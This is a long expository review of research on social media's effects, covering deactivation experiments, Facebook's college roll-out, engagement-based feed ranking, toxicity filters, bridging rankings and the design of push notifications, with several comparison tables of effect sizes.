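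The researchers combined the dates Facebook opened at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. They compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just received Facebook with changes over the same period at colleges whose access stayed the same. For example, if an index of poor mental health rose by 0.10 in the first group and 0.015 in the second, Facebook's estimated effect would be the difference, 0.085. This method removes the effects of permanent differences between colleges and of national trends that affect all students, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without Facebook. They checked this assumption in several ways, including by looking for differences in trends before Facebook arrived.

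Their actual estimate was also 0.085 standard deviations. They calculate that this equals a rise in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. More of the students whose age, sex and similar traits made them most susceptible to mental illness were diagnosed with depression, had therapy or took antidepressants. The harm also grew with time on the platform, at least over the first few semesters.

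Comparison with other students seems to have been the main cause. The effects were larger for students who lived off campus, came from poorer families or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank after Facebook arrived, when drinking was a common subject of posts.

Facebook had no news feed during the roll-out, so engagement-based ranking can hardly explain this harm. A platform that stopped ranking for engagement might still make some students unhappy by showing them parties they missed.

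The table puts the main estimates on one scale. The last column shows the percentile at which a person who started at the 50th would end up. Higher percentiles mean better mood or mental health.

| Study | What changed | Average effect in standard deviations | The 50th percentile becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Five extra weeks without Facebook | 0.060 better | 52.4th |
| Allcott and colleagues | Five extra weeks without Instagram | 0.041 better | 51.6th |
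| Burnell and colleagues | Limits on social media, or none at all | 0.17 better | 56.7th |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* (depression only) | Limits on social media, usually for one to three weeks | 0.22 better | 58.7th |
| Braghieri and colleagues | Facebook's arrival at a college | 0.085 worse | 46.6th |

Someone who quits a platform alone may miss invitations and jokes that their friends still share there, which offsets some of the benefit. Suppose that using a platform lowers a student's mood by 0.10 standard deviations, and that being the only one without it lowers their mood by 0.06. Quitting alone would then improve their mood by 0.04, and quitting with everyone else would improve it by 0.10. This pattern fits the students who wanted payment to quit TikTok alone but would have paid for everybody to quit. Quitting together could also be worse than quitting alone,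 because a person who quits alone can still hear about a party from friends who use the app. If the app were gone, nobody would hear about it that way.

The effect of Facebook's arrival at colleges is about 40% larger than the effect of leaving it in 2020. We'd expect this if experiments on individuals understate the harm, but the college study covers younger people and a very different Facebook, so the gap may have other causes.

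Studies of broadband also look at whole communities. Haidt and Rausch describe research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which young people's mental health worsened as high-speed internet spread, especially among girls and young women. They found one American study, covering 2000 to 2008, in which mental health improved, which its researchers attributed to a stronger local economy. Fast internet also brings games, films and pornography into the home, so these studies are weaker evidence about social media than the college study is.

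### What an average can hide

An average improvement of 0.06 standard deviations could come from very different patterns of harm.

| Who is worse off on the platform | Harm to each, in standard deviations | Average harm |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One user in five | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| One user in twenty | 1.20 | 0.06 |
| One user in ten, while the others are each 0.10 better off | 1.50 | 0.06 |

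In the first row, social media is a minor nuisance. In the third, it harms one user in twenty, and that harm is more than four times as large as the benefit of a typical psychological treatment. Experiments can narrow the possibilities by comparing groups of users. In 2020, the benefits of leaving did not differ significantly between people who had started out happier and unhappier, or between heavier and lighter users. But these comparisons split users into halves, and harm to a vulnerable twentieth could easily go undetected in groups that large.

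Even an effect that is the same for everyone can change how many people have very low well-being. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of about 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests clinical depression. If the scores follow a bell curve, 7.7% of people score below 41. Raising everybody's score by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a point and a half, would reduce that share to 5%, a third fewer people. Raising scores by 0.060 standard deviations, the effect found in the Facebook experiment, would reduce it to 6.8%, about a tenth fewer. Nobody has shown that people near the threshold gain as much as everybody else, as this assumes, but the calculation still explains how a campaigner and a sceptic can draw such different conclusions from effects of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

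Questions about mood also miss some harms. Blackmail, for example, harms a child regardless of how the average teenager feels. In an internal Instagram survey, 13% of users aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances on the app in the past week, and 28% had seen bullying. Haidt and Rausch sometimes stretch such figures. They apply the 13% to all 39 million American users aged 10 to 19 and arrive at 5.7 million victims a week, although 13% of 39 million is about 5.1 million and the survey figure covers only three of those ages. Snapchat was receiving about 10,000 reports of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) a month in 2022.

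### Effects on politics

Leaving Facebook may also change how people feel about political opponents. Haidt's *Yes, Social Media Really Is Undermining Democracy* cites the experiment before the 2018 midterms, in which four weeks without Facebook reduced polarisation. But many people get political news from social media, so a break could also leave them less well informed.

However, data from one month before one election are weak evidence about a country's politics. Experiments from 2020 that changed what people saw on Facebook, rather than removing their access to it, did not detect an effect on their opinions. Only about 6% of what people viewed on Facebook that year was political, and Meta has since reduced the share. Politics doesn't seem to explain the effects on mood, because Allcott and colleagues found no significant difference in those effects between people who were more and less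 politically active.

### What the evidence permits

All these studies measure the effect of a whole product. Someone who leaves Instagram gives up the ranking, ads, notifications and like counts, along with messages from friends and pictures of people who seem to be having a better time. Any of these could cause a harmful effect, and an average that shows no harm could include a damaging feature whose effect is offset by a useful service. To find out what a company could fix, researchers have to change one part at a time, as experiments with ranking and notifications do.

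The experiments suggest that adults who regularly use Facebook or Instagram, and are willing to leave for a fairly small payment, feel slightly better on average after a few weeks away. This doesn't show that the platforms make their lives worse overall, because a photo of a grandchild or a message from an old friend can be worth having even if it doesn't change how often someone feels anxious. There is a stronger case that Facebook harmed college students when it arrived, but it concerns an early version of the site.

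For adolescents, the evidence does not establish that social media caused most of the rise in mental illness. In 2024, a committee of the US National Academies found that research did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level, according to Techdirt's *Free Speech Experts*. The evidence also does not show that the platforms are safe, particularly for children of 12 or 13. They had the highest estimated risks in Melbourne, and the 40 restriction experiments did not include them. Haidt and Rausch would rather act now, and in July 2026 they and Ravi Iyer published a post on After Babel declaring Australia's minimum age of 16 a success. Evidence from trials with teenagers is starting to appear. EMARKETER's *Teen social media restrictions improved health despite social tradeoffs* describes findings that an overnight curfew was the easiest restriction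 for families to keep to and brought the most consistent reports of better sleep.

Vulnerable young people have the strongest claim to protection, but researchers don't yet agree on how to identify them. The college study found the most harm among students already prone to mental illness, while the 2020 election experiment found no clear difference by earlier mood. How strongly a child reacts to seeing others do better may help identify those at risk, since it predicted worsening depression in a study of early adolescents, while the amount of social media use did not. The most direct evidence comes from a trial, described by Haidt and Rausch, of 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25. Those who cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks became less depressed and anxious, and slept better, than those who carried on as usual.

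## What ranking for engagement does, and what ranking for something else costs

A company can change how it ranks posts without changing the rest of the app, including the ads, messages and friend lists. If engagement-based ranking causes much of the harm, changing it would be the simplest fix. Whether a company would do so depends on how much money it would lose. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers, who ask users about the posts a platform chose for them or alter the feed in users' web browsers. Some of the rest comes from academics who worked with Meta in 2020.

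### What Twitter's ranking selected

The usual comparison is with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from the accounts a user follows. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the two feeds for 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged what its author was feeling, reported how it made them feel, and said whether they wanted to see more like it.

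| How the ranked feed differed from the chronological one | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' opinion of their political opponents after reading | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
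| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also made readers slightly happier, so the ranking favoured strong feelings in general, though it favoured anger much more than the others. People liked the ranked feed a little more overall but liked its political tweets less. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. For political tweets, then, engagement was a poor guide to what people said they wanted, much as the empty bowl of chips misleads the party host in Kleinberg and colleagues' example.

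The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they reported their feelings immediately after reading each tweet. The study is therefore good evidence about what the ranking selected but weak evidence about lasting effects on people. Ranking also doesn't make every part of a feed more extreme. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that ranking reduced the amount of news Twitter users saw and may have made that news more moderate.

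One alternative is to rank posts by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by giving each tweet 1 point if the reader wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then keeping the ten tweets with the most points. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed.

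People apparently object to hostility more when they are its target. Ranking posts by users' survey answers, which many reformers favour, could therefore produce a more pleasant feed that still encourages contempt for the other party. Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to put the less hostile tweet first when two had the same survey score. This greatly reduced hostility without showing readers more from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by opponents.

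Replacing one kind of engagement with another may not help much. Facebook's 2018 change to encourage "meaningful" social interaction made no measurable difference to users' wellbeing, and angry comments are interactions just as friendly ones are. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, said in 2021 that a company that ranks for likes, reshares and comments will keep prioritising "polarizing, hateful content" (quoted in Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues). *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines the feeds of 715 Americans and traces the mismatch between X's feed and its users' stated values to tensions in what people engage with.

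### Switching the ranking off

During the 2020 American presidential election, Guess and other academics worked with Meta to test whether replacing the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one would make people less hostile. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that users given the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and engaged with the platforms less, but Guess's team detected no change in their polarisation or political attitudes.

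Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching a ranking off might not undo its earlier effects. X offers both a ranked and a chronological feed, so they could test this without the company's help. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on one feed or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the ranking on and off separately.

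People who switched the ranking on became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations. Afterwards, 82% of them were using X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. Their opinions on policy and current events also moved to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 41% held an unfavourable view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33% of those who stayed. People who switched the ranking off showed no such shift to the left. Their engagement fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. Neither switch affected people's wellbeing or hostility towards the other party.

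This is partly because of the accounts people followed. X's ranking promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after returning to a chronological feed, so it still showed them the activists' posts. Switching people to a chronological feed after years on a ranked one is therefore a poor test of life without ranking. This makes the 2020 result less reassuring, since Facebook and Instagram users had also lived with ranking for years. Whether a move to the right counts as harm depends on one's politics, but a company's power to move opinion through a default setting should worry people on either side.

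Users' own choices matter too. Milli and colleagues point to studies in which people often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other websites. These studies challenged the once common belief that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step towards extreme videos. Changing the ranking would not stop people from subscribing to channels they had gone looking for.

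### Hiding toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues changed the content of the feed more directly, in the experiment mentioned earlier as evidence that harmful posts can be profitable. They recruited 742 people, mostly through ads on Twitter, and had them install a browser extension. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a random group of them, and did so for six weeks without telling them. Software estimated what share of readers would call each post or comment toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, which was 7% of all posts, comments and replies.

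Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%, and ad impressions fell by 27%. On Twitter, ad impressions fell by 6%. Facebook users saw fewer ads per minute, so measuring only time would have missed most of the lost revenue. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand impressions, Facebook lost about 1.5 cents per user per day. Participants also spent 1.8 minutes a day more on other websites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that cleaned up its feed would therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors.

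Users whose extension hid toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. If a platform hid toxic posts from everyone, users would probably write fewer of them over time.

To find out why toxic posts hold people's attention, the researchers showed posts to 4,120 people in a separate survey experiment. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. The researchers attribute this to curiosity. They also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts again. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. People did not want more for a post with swearing, and rated it more entertaining than a clean version. A toxicity filter will therefore remove some posts that people enjoy along with some that upset them.

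Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement. Lower toxicity can be hard to separate from lower engagement, even in principle. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), a large experiment on online behaviour, users shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts overall and partly because they became less likely to share the toxic posts they did see. An advertising-funded company loses revenue when a benefit like this comes from people using its platform less.

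However, changing a feed tuned for engagement does not always reduce engagement. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite another of the 2020 experiments with Meta, in which Nyhan and other researchers showed Facebook users fewer posts from like-minded sources. The time people spent on the platform did not change.

It is less clear that hiding toxic posts makes people feel better. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, ran a similar six-week experiment with 664 desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit, and measured symptoms of anxiety and depression with standard medical questionnaires. Among people with the filter, symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. For some people in the comparison group, the extension hid an equal share of posts at random. This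 had no effect on mental health, so the gaps in the feed can't explain the result.

Loneliness may explain why filtering out toxic posts worsened users' symptoms. People with the filter became lonelier, and their symptoms worsened most if much of their feed came from ordinary people like themselves. The filter had almost no effect on people who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics. Toxic posts often come from people the user knows or agrees with, and hiding the posts also hides what those people are arguing about. The researchers suggest that platforms could put a warning on such posts and let users decide whether to read them, or moderate friends more lightly than influencers and institutions.

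The effect is surprisingly large, two and a half times the improvement people got from leaving Facebook for five extra weeks in the much larger 2020 experiment. The margin of error runs from about 0.05 to 0.25, so the true effect could be far smaller. But the symptoms were still worse twelve weeks after the start, and the results were similar during and outside an election campaign. Until someone repeats the experiment on a larger scale, it is unsafe to assume that removing unpleasant posts improves the mood of the people who would have read them. A platform may still have good reasons to remove them, since abuse harms its targets, whom this experiment did not study.

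### Ranking for approval across divides

A platform could also look for posts that people on opposite sides of a dispute both value. Researchers call this bridging. In its simplest form, a platform collects ratings from two groups that usually disagree and ranks each post by the lower of the two:

bridging score = the lower of (group A's rating, group B's rating)

The table compares this with an ordinary average, using invented ratings from 1 to 5.

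| Post | Democrats' rating | Republicans' rating | Average | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mockery of a Republican senator | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 2 |
| A plan to repair a flooded town | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The average puts the mockery first because its fans like it so much. The bridging score puts the flood plan first, and the mockery's author can raise its score only by making it more acceptable to Republicans. X uses the same idea to choose which Community Notes to show, the corrections that users write for misleading posts, and Meta has used it to rank comments. But an accurate post will score badly if one side doesn't want to hear it.

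Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran the largest independent test of bridging and related ideas. They invited researchers to propose rankings that might reduce hostility, and chose three of the entries with the help of expert judges. They added two simple rankings of their own. A browser extension then altered the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of randomly chosen participants from about September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the American presidential election. The study had 9,386 participants, 2,729 of whom kept their normal feeds. The five rankings worked as follows:

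- *Uprank Bridging* moved posts and comments up if software detected qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning in them.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same, but also moved posts down for insults, threats, scaremongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with surprising ones, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political posts with others that a language model thought both the average Democrat and the average Republican would value. A post needed at least 3 out of 5 from each side.
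- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 credible news sources of varied politics, until they made up as much as 15% of the feed.

Only *Diverse Approval* ranks by approval across groups in the strict sense. The first two look for a style of writing that ought to win such approval. The score in the second combines three averages:

score = bridging qualities − ½ × manipulative qualities − ½ × toxic qualities

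The researchers measured affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. They also asked whether people had recently learned something useful, made a meaningful connection or seen something upsetting on each platform. The table shows each ranking's effect on both measures, in standard deviations, and on time spent. The percentages give the change in minutes as a share of the average in each part of the study. A dagger marks results with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance if the ranking had no effect.

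| Ranking | Polarisation | User experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X | Time on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −6% | +5% | −11% |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | −7%† | +16%† | −12%† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −8%† | +12%† | −8% |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +1% | −17%† | +1% |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | −7%† | +6% | −2% |

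The paper's headline figures for time are 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.32 more on X. These almost exactly match the results for the two *Uprank* rankings alone, so the separate results are a better guide.

All five rankings reduced polarisation in the sample, by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from an average of 40. This gap has widened by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo about two and a half years of widening. But the experiment found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news, empathy with opponents or support for political violence. Users also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mostly with *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*, which filled people's feeds with posts from accounts they had not chosen.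 The evidence for worse experiences overall was stronger than the evidence for less polarisation.

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* had the best results. It reduced polarisation without clearly worsening people's experience, and it had no effect on wellbeing, with a margin of error of about 0.05 standard deviations. The two studies used different questionnaires, but their results suggest that moving toxic posts down the feed is safer for readers than hiding them.

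*Diverse Approval* had the smallest effect on polarisation and cut the time people spent on X by a sixth. This is disappointing for supporters of bridging, but it wasn't a fair trial of the method as a platform would use it. X has ratings of each Community Note from real people on both sides. The researchers had only a language model's estimates of how an average Democrat and an average Republican would respond, and did not check these systematically. They also drew everyone's replacement posts from one pool, regardless of what each user liked.

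The increases in time on X are the most encouraging result for reformers. Stray and colleagues infer that X's ranking was not the best possible even for the company, so a better feed could have served both users and the business. They may be right, but a few heavy users account for most of the time on X. Before the experiment, the median participant who used X on a computer spent well under a minute a day on it, while the average was almost six minutes. Small changes in how long a few people spent on X could therefore change the average a lot.

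Other evidence suggests the effect on polarisation is real. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues moved posts expressing hostility to political opponents up or down in people's X feeds. Ten days with fewer such posts near the top reduced polarisation by 2.1 points, according to Stray and colleagues. The earlier experiments with Meta, including the one by Nyhan and colleagues, found no effect on polarisation, but they changed where posts came from or how they spread and did not select for less hostile posts.

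Similar methods may improve comment sections. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) found that people thought a discussion was more respectful, trustworthy and interesting when constructive and curious comments came first.

### What simulations can add

A browser extension changes one person's feed, so it can't show how a whole network would rearrange if everyone's feed changed. Researchers can explore this with a simulation. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, built one from Italian Twitter data for 2018 to 2022 on users who retweeted leading politicians and news outlets. The simulation first estimates which of these accounts' tweets each user sees, based on how often the accounts post and what similar users have retweeted.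 It then estimates whether the user retweets what they see.

Pisani and colleagues fitted the model to each month's data, then replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Users spread their attention over more leaders, and the audiences of different leaders overlapped more. Both changes appeared in every month, and retweets fell modestly. The researchers then looked for a ranking that would improve variety, overlap and retweets together. The one they found produced only about a tenth of the chronological feed's gains in variety and overlap. In this model, at least, a platform has to give up some retweets to make debate much healthier.

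The result helps explain why the 2020 experiment with chronological feeds found no change in attitudes. A debate can become less divided because audiences mix more, even if no individual changes their mind. But the simulation keeps the leaders' posts fixed, so it leaves out what politicians and newspapers might do to win attention under a new ranking. Simulated users also never retweet a leader they did not retweet the month before, which probably makes the simulated audiences more separate than the real ones.

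Other researchers simulate a whole network by having language models play the users. If such a network had no engagement-based ranking, but its users still formed like-minded groups and a few accounts still got most of the attention, that would show that following and reposting can be enough to cause both problems. A company that removed its ranking might therefore still have them. The simulation would not show how much ranking contributes to these problems on a real platform, because the result would depend on how closely the simulated users resemble people. Pisani and colleagues call checking such simulations against real groups a central unsolved problem. Their own model is easier to check, and its monthly estimates of how divided the debate was had a correlation of 0.61 with the real figures.

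### How large the trade-off looks

The table brings the field experiments together.

| Trial | What changed | Benefit found | Engagement lost or gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram | No detectable change in polarisation or attitudes | Fell |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Fewer posts from like-minded sources on Facebook | No detectable change in polarisation | No change in time spent |
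| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological feed on X for seven weeks, for people used to the ranked one | No detectable change in polarisation or attitudes | Down 0.06 standard deviations, possibly by chance |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Toxic posts hidden for six weeks | Users' own posts 25–30% less toxic | Facebook time down 9%; ad impressions down 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down on X for ten days | Polarisation down 2.1 points | Too short to judge |
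| Stray and colleagues | Five new rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, for up to six months | Polarisation down 1.5 points on average | Facebook from −8% to +1%; X from −17% to +16% |

When researchers make Facebook's feed less hostile, people usually spend 5% to 9% less time on it. The results for X are mixed, with some showing more time spent and others less. Across the three platforms in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, no ranking changed total time by more than about 4%. If people spent 7% less time across all of Meta's apps, and ad load and prices stayed the same, Meta's revenue would fall by about $4.4 billion a quarter. That is nearly a fifth of its operating income before the charge for the settlement over teenagers' mental health, but Meta would still be very profitable.

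The benefits in these trials are also small. A company might reasonably object to giving up billions of dollars to narrow a 40-point gap by 1.5 points. The trials offer little support to critics who expect a new ranking to repair politics or to companies that say a gentler feed would ruin them.

The trials may understate the benefits. The extensions worked only on computers, while people do most of their scrolling on phones. The toxic-content experiment suggests that people copy the tone of what they read, but participants' friends kept their old feeds and went on writing the same kinds of posts. Politicians, journalists and influencers had no reason to change their style for a few thousand participants, but they might if a whole platform stopped rewarding outrage.

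Trials by outside researchers may overestimate or underestimate how much use a platform would lose by changing its ranking. An outside researcher can rearrange only the first few dozen posts that the platform sends, most of which it has already selected for engagement. The company could search its full supply for posts that are both civil and interesting, test hundreds of versions of the ranking and keep the one that reduces use the least. It could also win back some of the lost time through better retention, as YouTube did within three months of lowering the scores of trashy videos. On the other hand, if every user became a little less active, everyone would have fewer new posts and replies to come back for. A trial in which only the participants cut back would not measure this effect.

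The Prosocial Ranking Challenge left ads where they were in the feed and reported time spent and engagement, but did not count ad impressions. In the toxic-content experiment, ad impressions on Facebook fell three times as fast as time spent. If the same happened with other rankings, the figures for time spent would greatly understate the cost of reform. Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving social media for democratic discourse* that a design which reduces ad impressions too much is unlikely to survive, whatever else it achieves.

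The companies could measure all this far better than outsiders can. Meta could give everyone in some regions a new ranking for a year, on phones as well as computers, and leave the ranking unchanged in similar regions. The comparison would include how friends and influencers responded to the change, and would show how much advertising revenue the company lost.

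## What smartphones and push notifications add

Several of the ranking trials left out phones. People take their phones to work and to bed, so a platform can earn money at hours when people used to be away from a screen. Advertising revenue moved from desktop computers to phones during the 2010s, as users did.

Phones also let a platform start a visit. Apple opened its push service to app developers in 2009, and since then an app has been able to put a message in front of somebody who is doing something else. The minutes in the revenue formula have two parts:

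minutes per user = visits × minutes per visit

Ranking mainly affects how long people stay on each visit, while notifications affect how often they visit. A social network can do harm without either. Facebook worsened students' mental health when it arrived at American colleges, before it had a news feed and before the iPhone existed.

In 2015 Facebook's app began offering notifications about local events, news, weather and nearby places to eat. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Facebook users want more notifications* suggested the company might be responding to its fading appeal, since it was the only major network whose use fell in 2014. People find some notifications useful. In the Engaging News Project's *Mobile News Notifications*, half the respondents said notifications had led them to use a news app or website, and in some cases people learned from them.

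### How a platform decides to send a notification

*Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Twitter decided whether to send a user a push notification. Its software went through all users at regular intervals. For each user who had not reached a daily limit, it gathered posts that might interest them and picked the best one. A model then predicted the chance that the user would open a notification about that post. If the chance was above a threshold, which differed between six types of user, the software sent the notification.

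Without a threshold or a limit, software that considers only the next few minutes would send everything, because nobody can open a notification they never received. The costs come later, when people learn to ignore the app's notifications, mute them or delete the app. Put in terms of money, the company's calculation is roughly:

value of sending = (extra chance of a visit × revenue per visit) − (chance of muting × revenue lost from later visits)

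Suppose a visit earns the company 2 cents, a notification raises the chance of a visit by 5 percentage points, and someone who mutes the app makes 100 fewer visits over the following years. Each notification then earns 0.1 cents on average, and each person who mutes the app costs the company $2, so sending notifications is profitable as long as fewer than one in 2,000 makes someone mute the app. The company interrupts people twenty times for each extra visit, but it loses money only when an interruption annoys someone enough to mute the app.

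O'Brien and colleagues tried to improve on Twitter's thresholds by looking further ahead. In past data, people who had just opened several notifications in a row were more likely than usual to open the next, and people who had just ignored several were less likely to. The new software set its threshold according to the user's current run of opened or ignored notifications, aiming to maximise the number opened over the following days. Some runs have causes other than the earlier notifications (a person might open notifications only at weekends), so the researchers tested versions with different assumptions about how much one notification affects the response to the next. The table compares each version with Twitter's existing system over the 33-day test.

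| Version | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send everything, up to the usual daily limit | +17% | −12% | +0.4% |
| Send everything, with the limit raised by two | +25% | −16% | +0.5% |
| New software, mildest version | −6% | +8% | +0.2% |
| New software, two stricter versions | −13% | +14% to +15% | −0.2% to −0.3% |

The mildest version improved on the old system on every measure. But sending every notification produced the most daily users, even though people opened the extra notifications only about a fifth as often as the usual ones. No version clearly changed the number of people who switched notifications off, which few people do in any given month. A company that judged the test by daily users alone would have chosen to send every notification.

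O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that people may open a notification and get nothing of value from it, but their software counts every opened notification as a success.

Instagram uses a different calculation for its daily digests, which list new stories from accounts a person follows. Meta (2022) found that choosing recipients by their chance of clicking sent many digests to active users who would have seen the stories anyway. Its engineers therefore dropped half of the digests at random and trained a model on the results to predict the difference each one makes:

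value of a digest = chance of using Instagram if it is sent − chance of using Instagram if it is not

Instagram then sent far fewer digests and saw no decline in engagement. Meta presents this as an improvement for users as well, and for active users it probably was. The hypothetical figures below show who might get the digests instead.

| | Someone who opens Instagram every day | Someone trying to use it less |
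|---|---|---|
| Chance of clicking on the digest | 40% | 25% |
| Chance of using Instagram without it | 98% | 30% |
| Chance of using Instagram with it | 99% | 50% |
| Value of the digest to Instagram | 1 point | 20 points |

The old method would favour the first person, and the new one would favour the second. The model can't distinguish somebody who has forgotten about Instagram from somebody who is staying away on purpose, and it gives both a high score if a digest is likely to bring them back. A platform could correct this by asking people which notifications they were glad to get. Facebook said it would send fewer Messenger reminders to people who enjoyed them less, according to Engadget's *Facebook will send fewer 'you are now connected' Messenger reminders* (2018). But software that measures enjoyment by what people tap on will make the same mistake.

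### What happens when notifications stop

In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (Pielot and Rello, 2016), 30 volunteers turned off the alerts on all their devices for 24 hours and compared that day with a normal one. Half had the quiet day first. The researchers had planned a week without alerts but cut it to a day because so many people refused to take part. Volunteers rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a series of statements.

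| Statement | Normal day | Day without notifications |
|---|---|---|
| I felt distracted | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| I felt productive | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| I felt worried about missing notifications | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| I felt connected with my social group | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| I felt stressed | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Twelve people said they checked their phones more often than usual, and some had friends who got angry about slow replies. People whose friends already expected slow replies did not have this problem. After that day, 22 of the 30 said they would change how they handled notifications. Two years later, 13 of those 22 had done what they planned and 4 had done part of it. The ratings are only a rough guide because there were so few volunteers, all of them office workers, students or other professionals.

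For *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) recruited smartphone owners in India through an online marketplace for small jobs. After a normal week, an app on each person's phone delivered notifications for two weeks either as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9 am, 3 pm and 9 pm) or never. People could still open any app to look for messages. The results cover the 237 people who answered at least three-quarters of the daily surveys. Hourly delivery made almost no difference. The table compares the other two groups with people who got their notifications as usual, in standard deviations. A dagger marks results that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

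| Outcome | Three batches a day | No notifications |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | −0.65† | +0.10 |
| Stress | −0.56† | +0.07 |
| Feeling productive | +0.58† | +0.23 |
| Unlocking the phone | −0.60† | −0.30 |
| Anxiety | +0.17 | +0.56† |
| Fear of missing out on the phone | +0.43† | +0.60† |

Delivering notifications in three batches a day brought most of the benefits people might hope for from silencing them, while complete silence made people anxious without helping them concentrate. The effects are suspiciously large, though. Giving up social media for a few weeks improves well-being by perhaps 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations, and it would be odd if rescheduling notifications did three times as much. With about 60 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of around half a standard deviation or more, so those it found are likely overestimates. The researchers also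 measured more than two dozen outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. However, participants asked some weeks later did not report having noticed the benefits, so wishful answers probably don't explain them.

People without notifications may have been anxious partly because their friends and colleagues still had them and expected quick replies, as in a collective trap. If everyone in an office got messages only at 9 am and 3 pm, nobody would expect an answer at 10.

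Reducing phone use may also work better than giving it up. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German trial in which, for a week, people either gave up their smartphones or used them an hour less each day. Both groups felt better than people who made no change, but four months later the benefits were larger and steadier in the group that had only cut down. The trial relied on people's own estimates of their phone use, which are often wrong.

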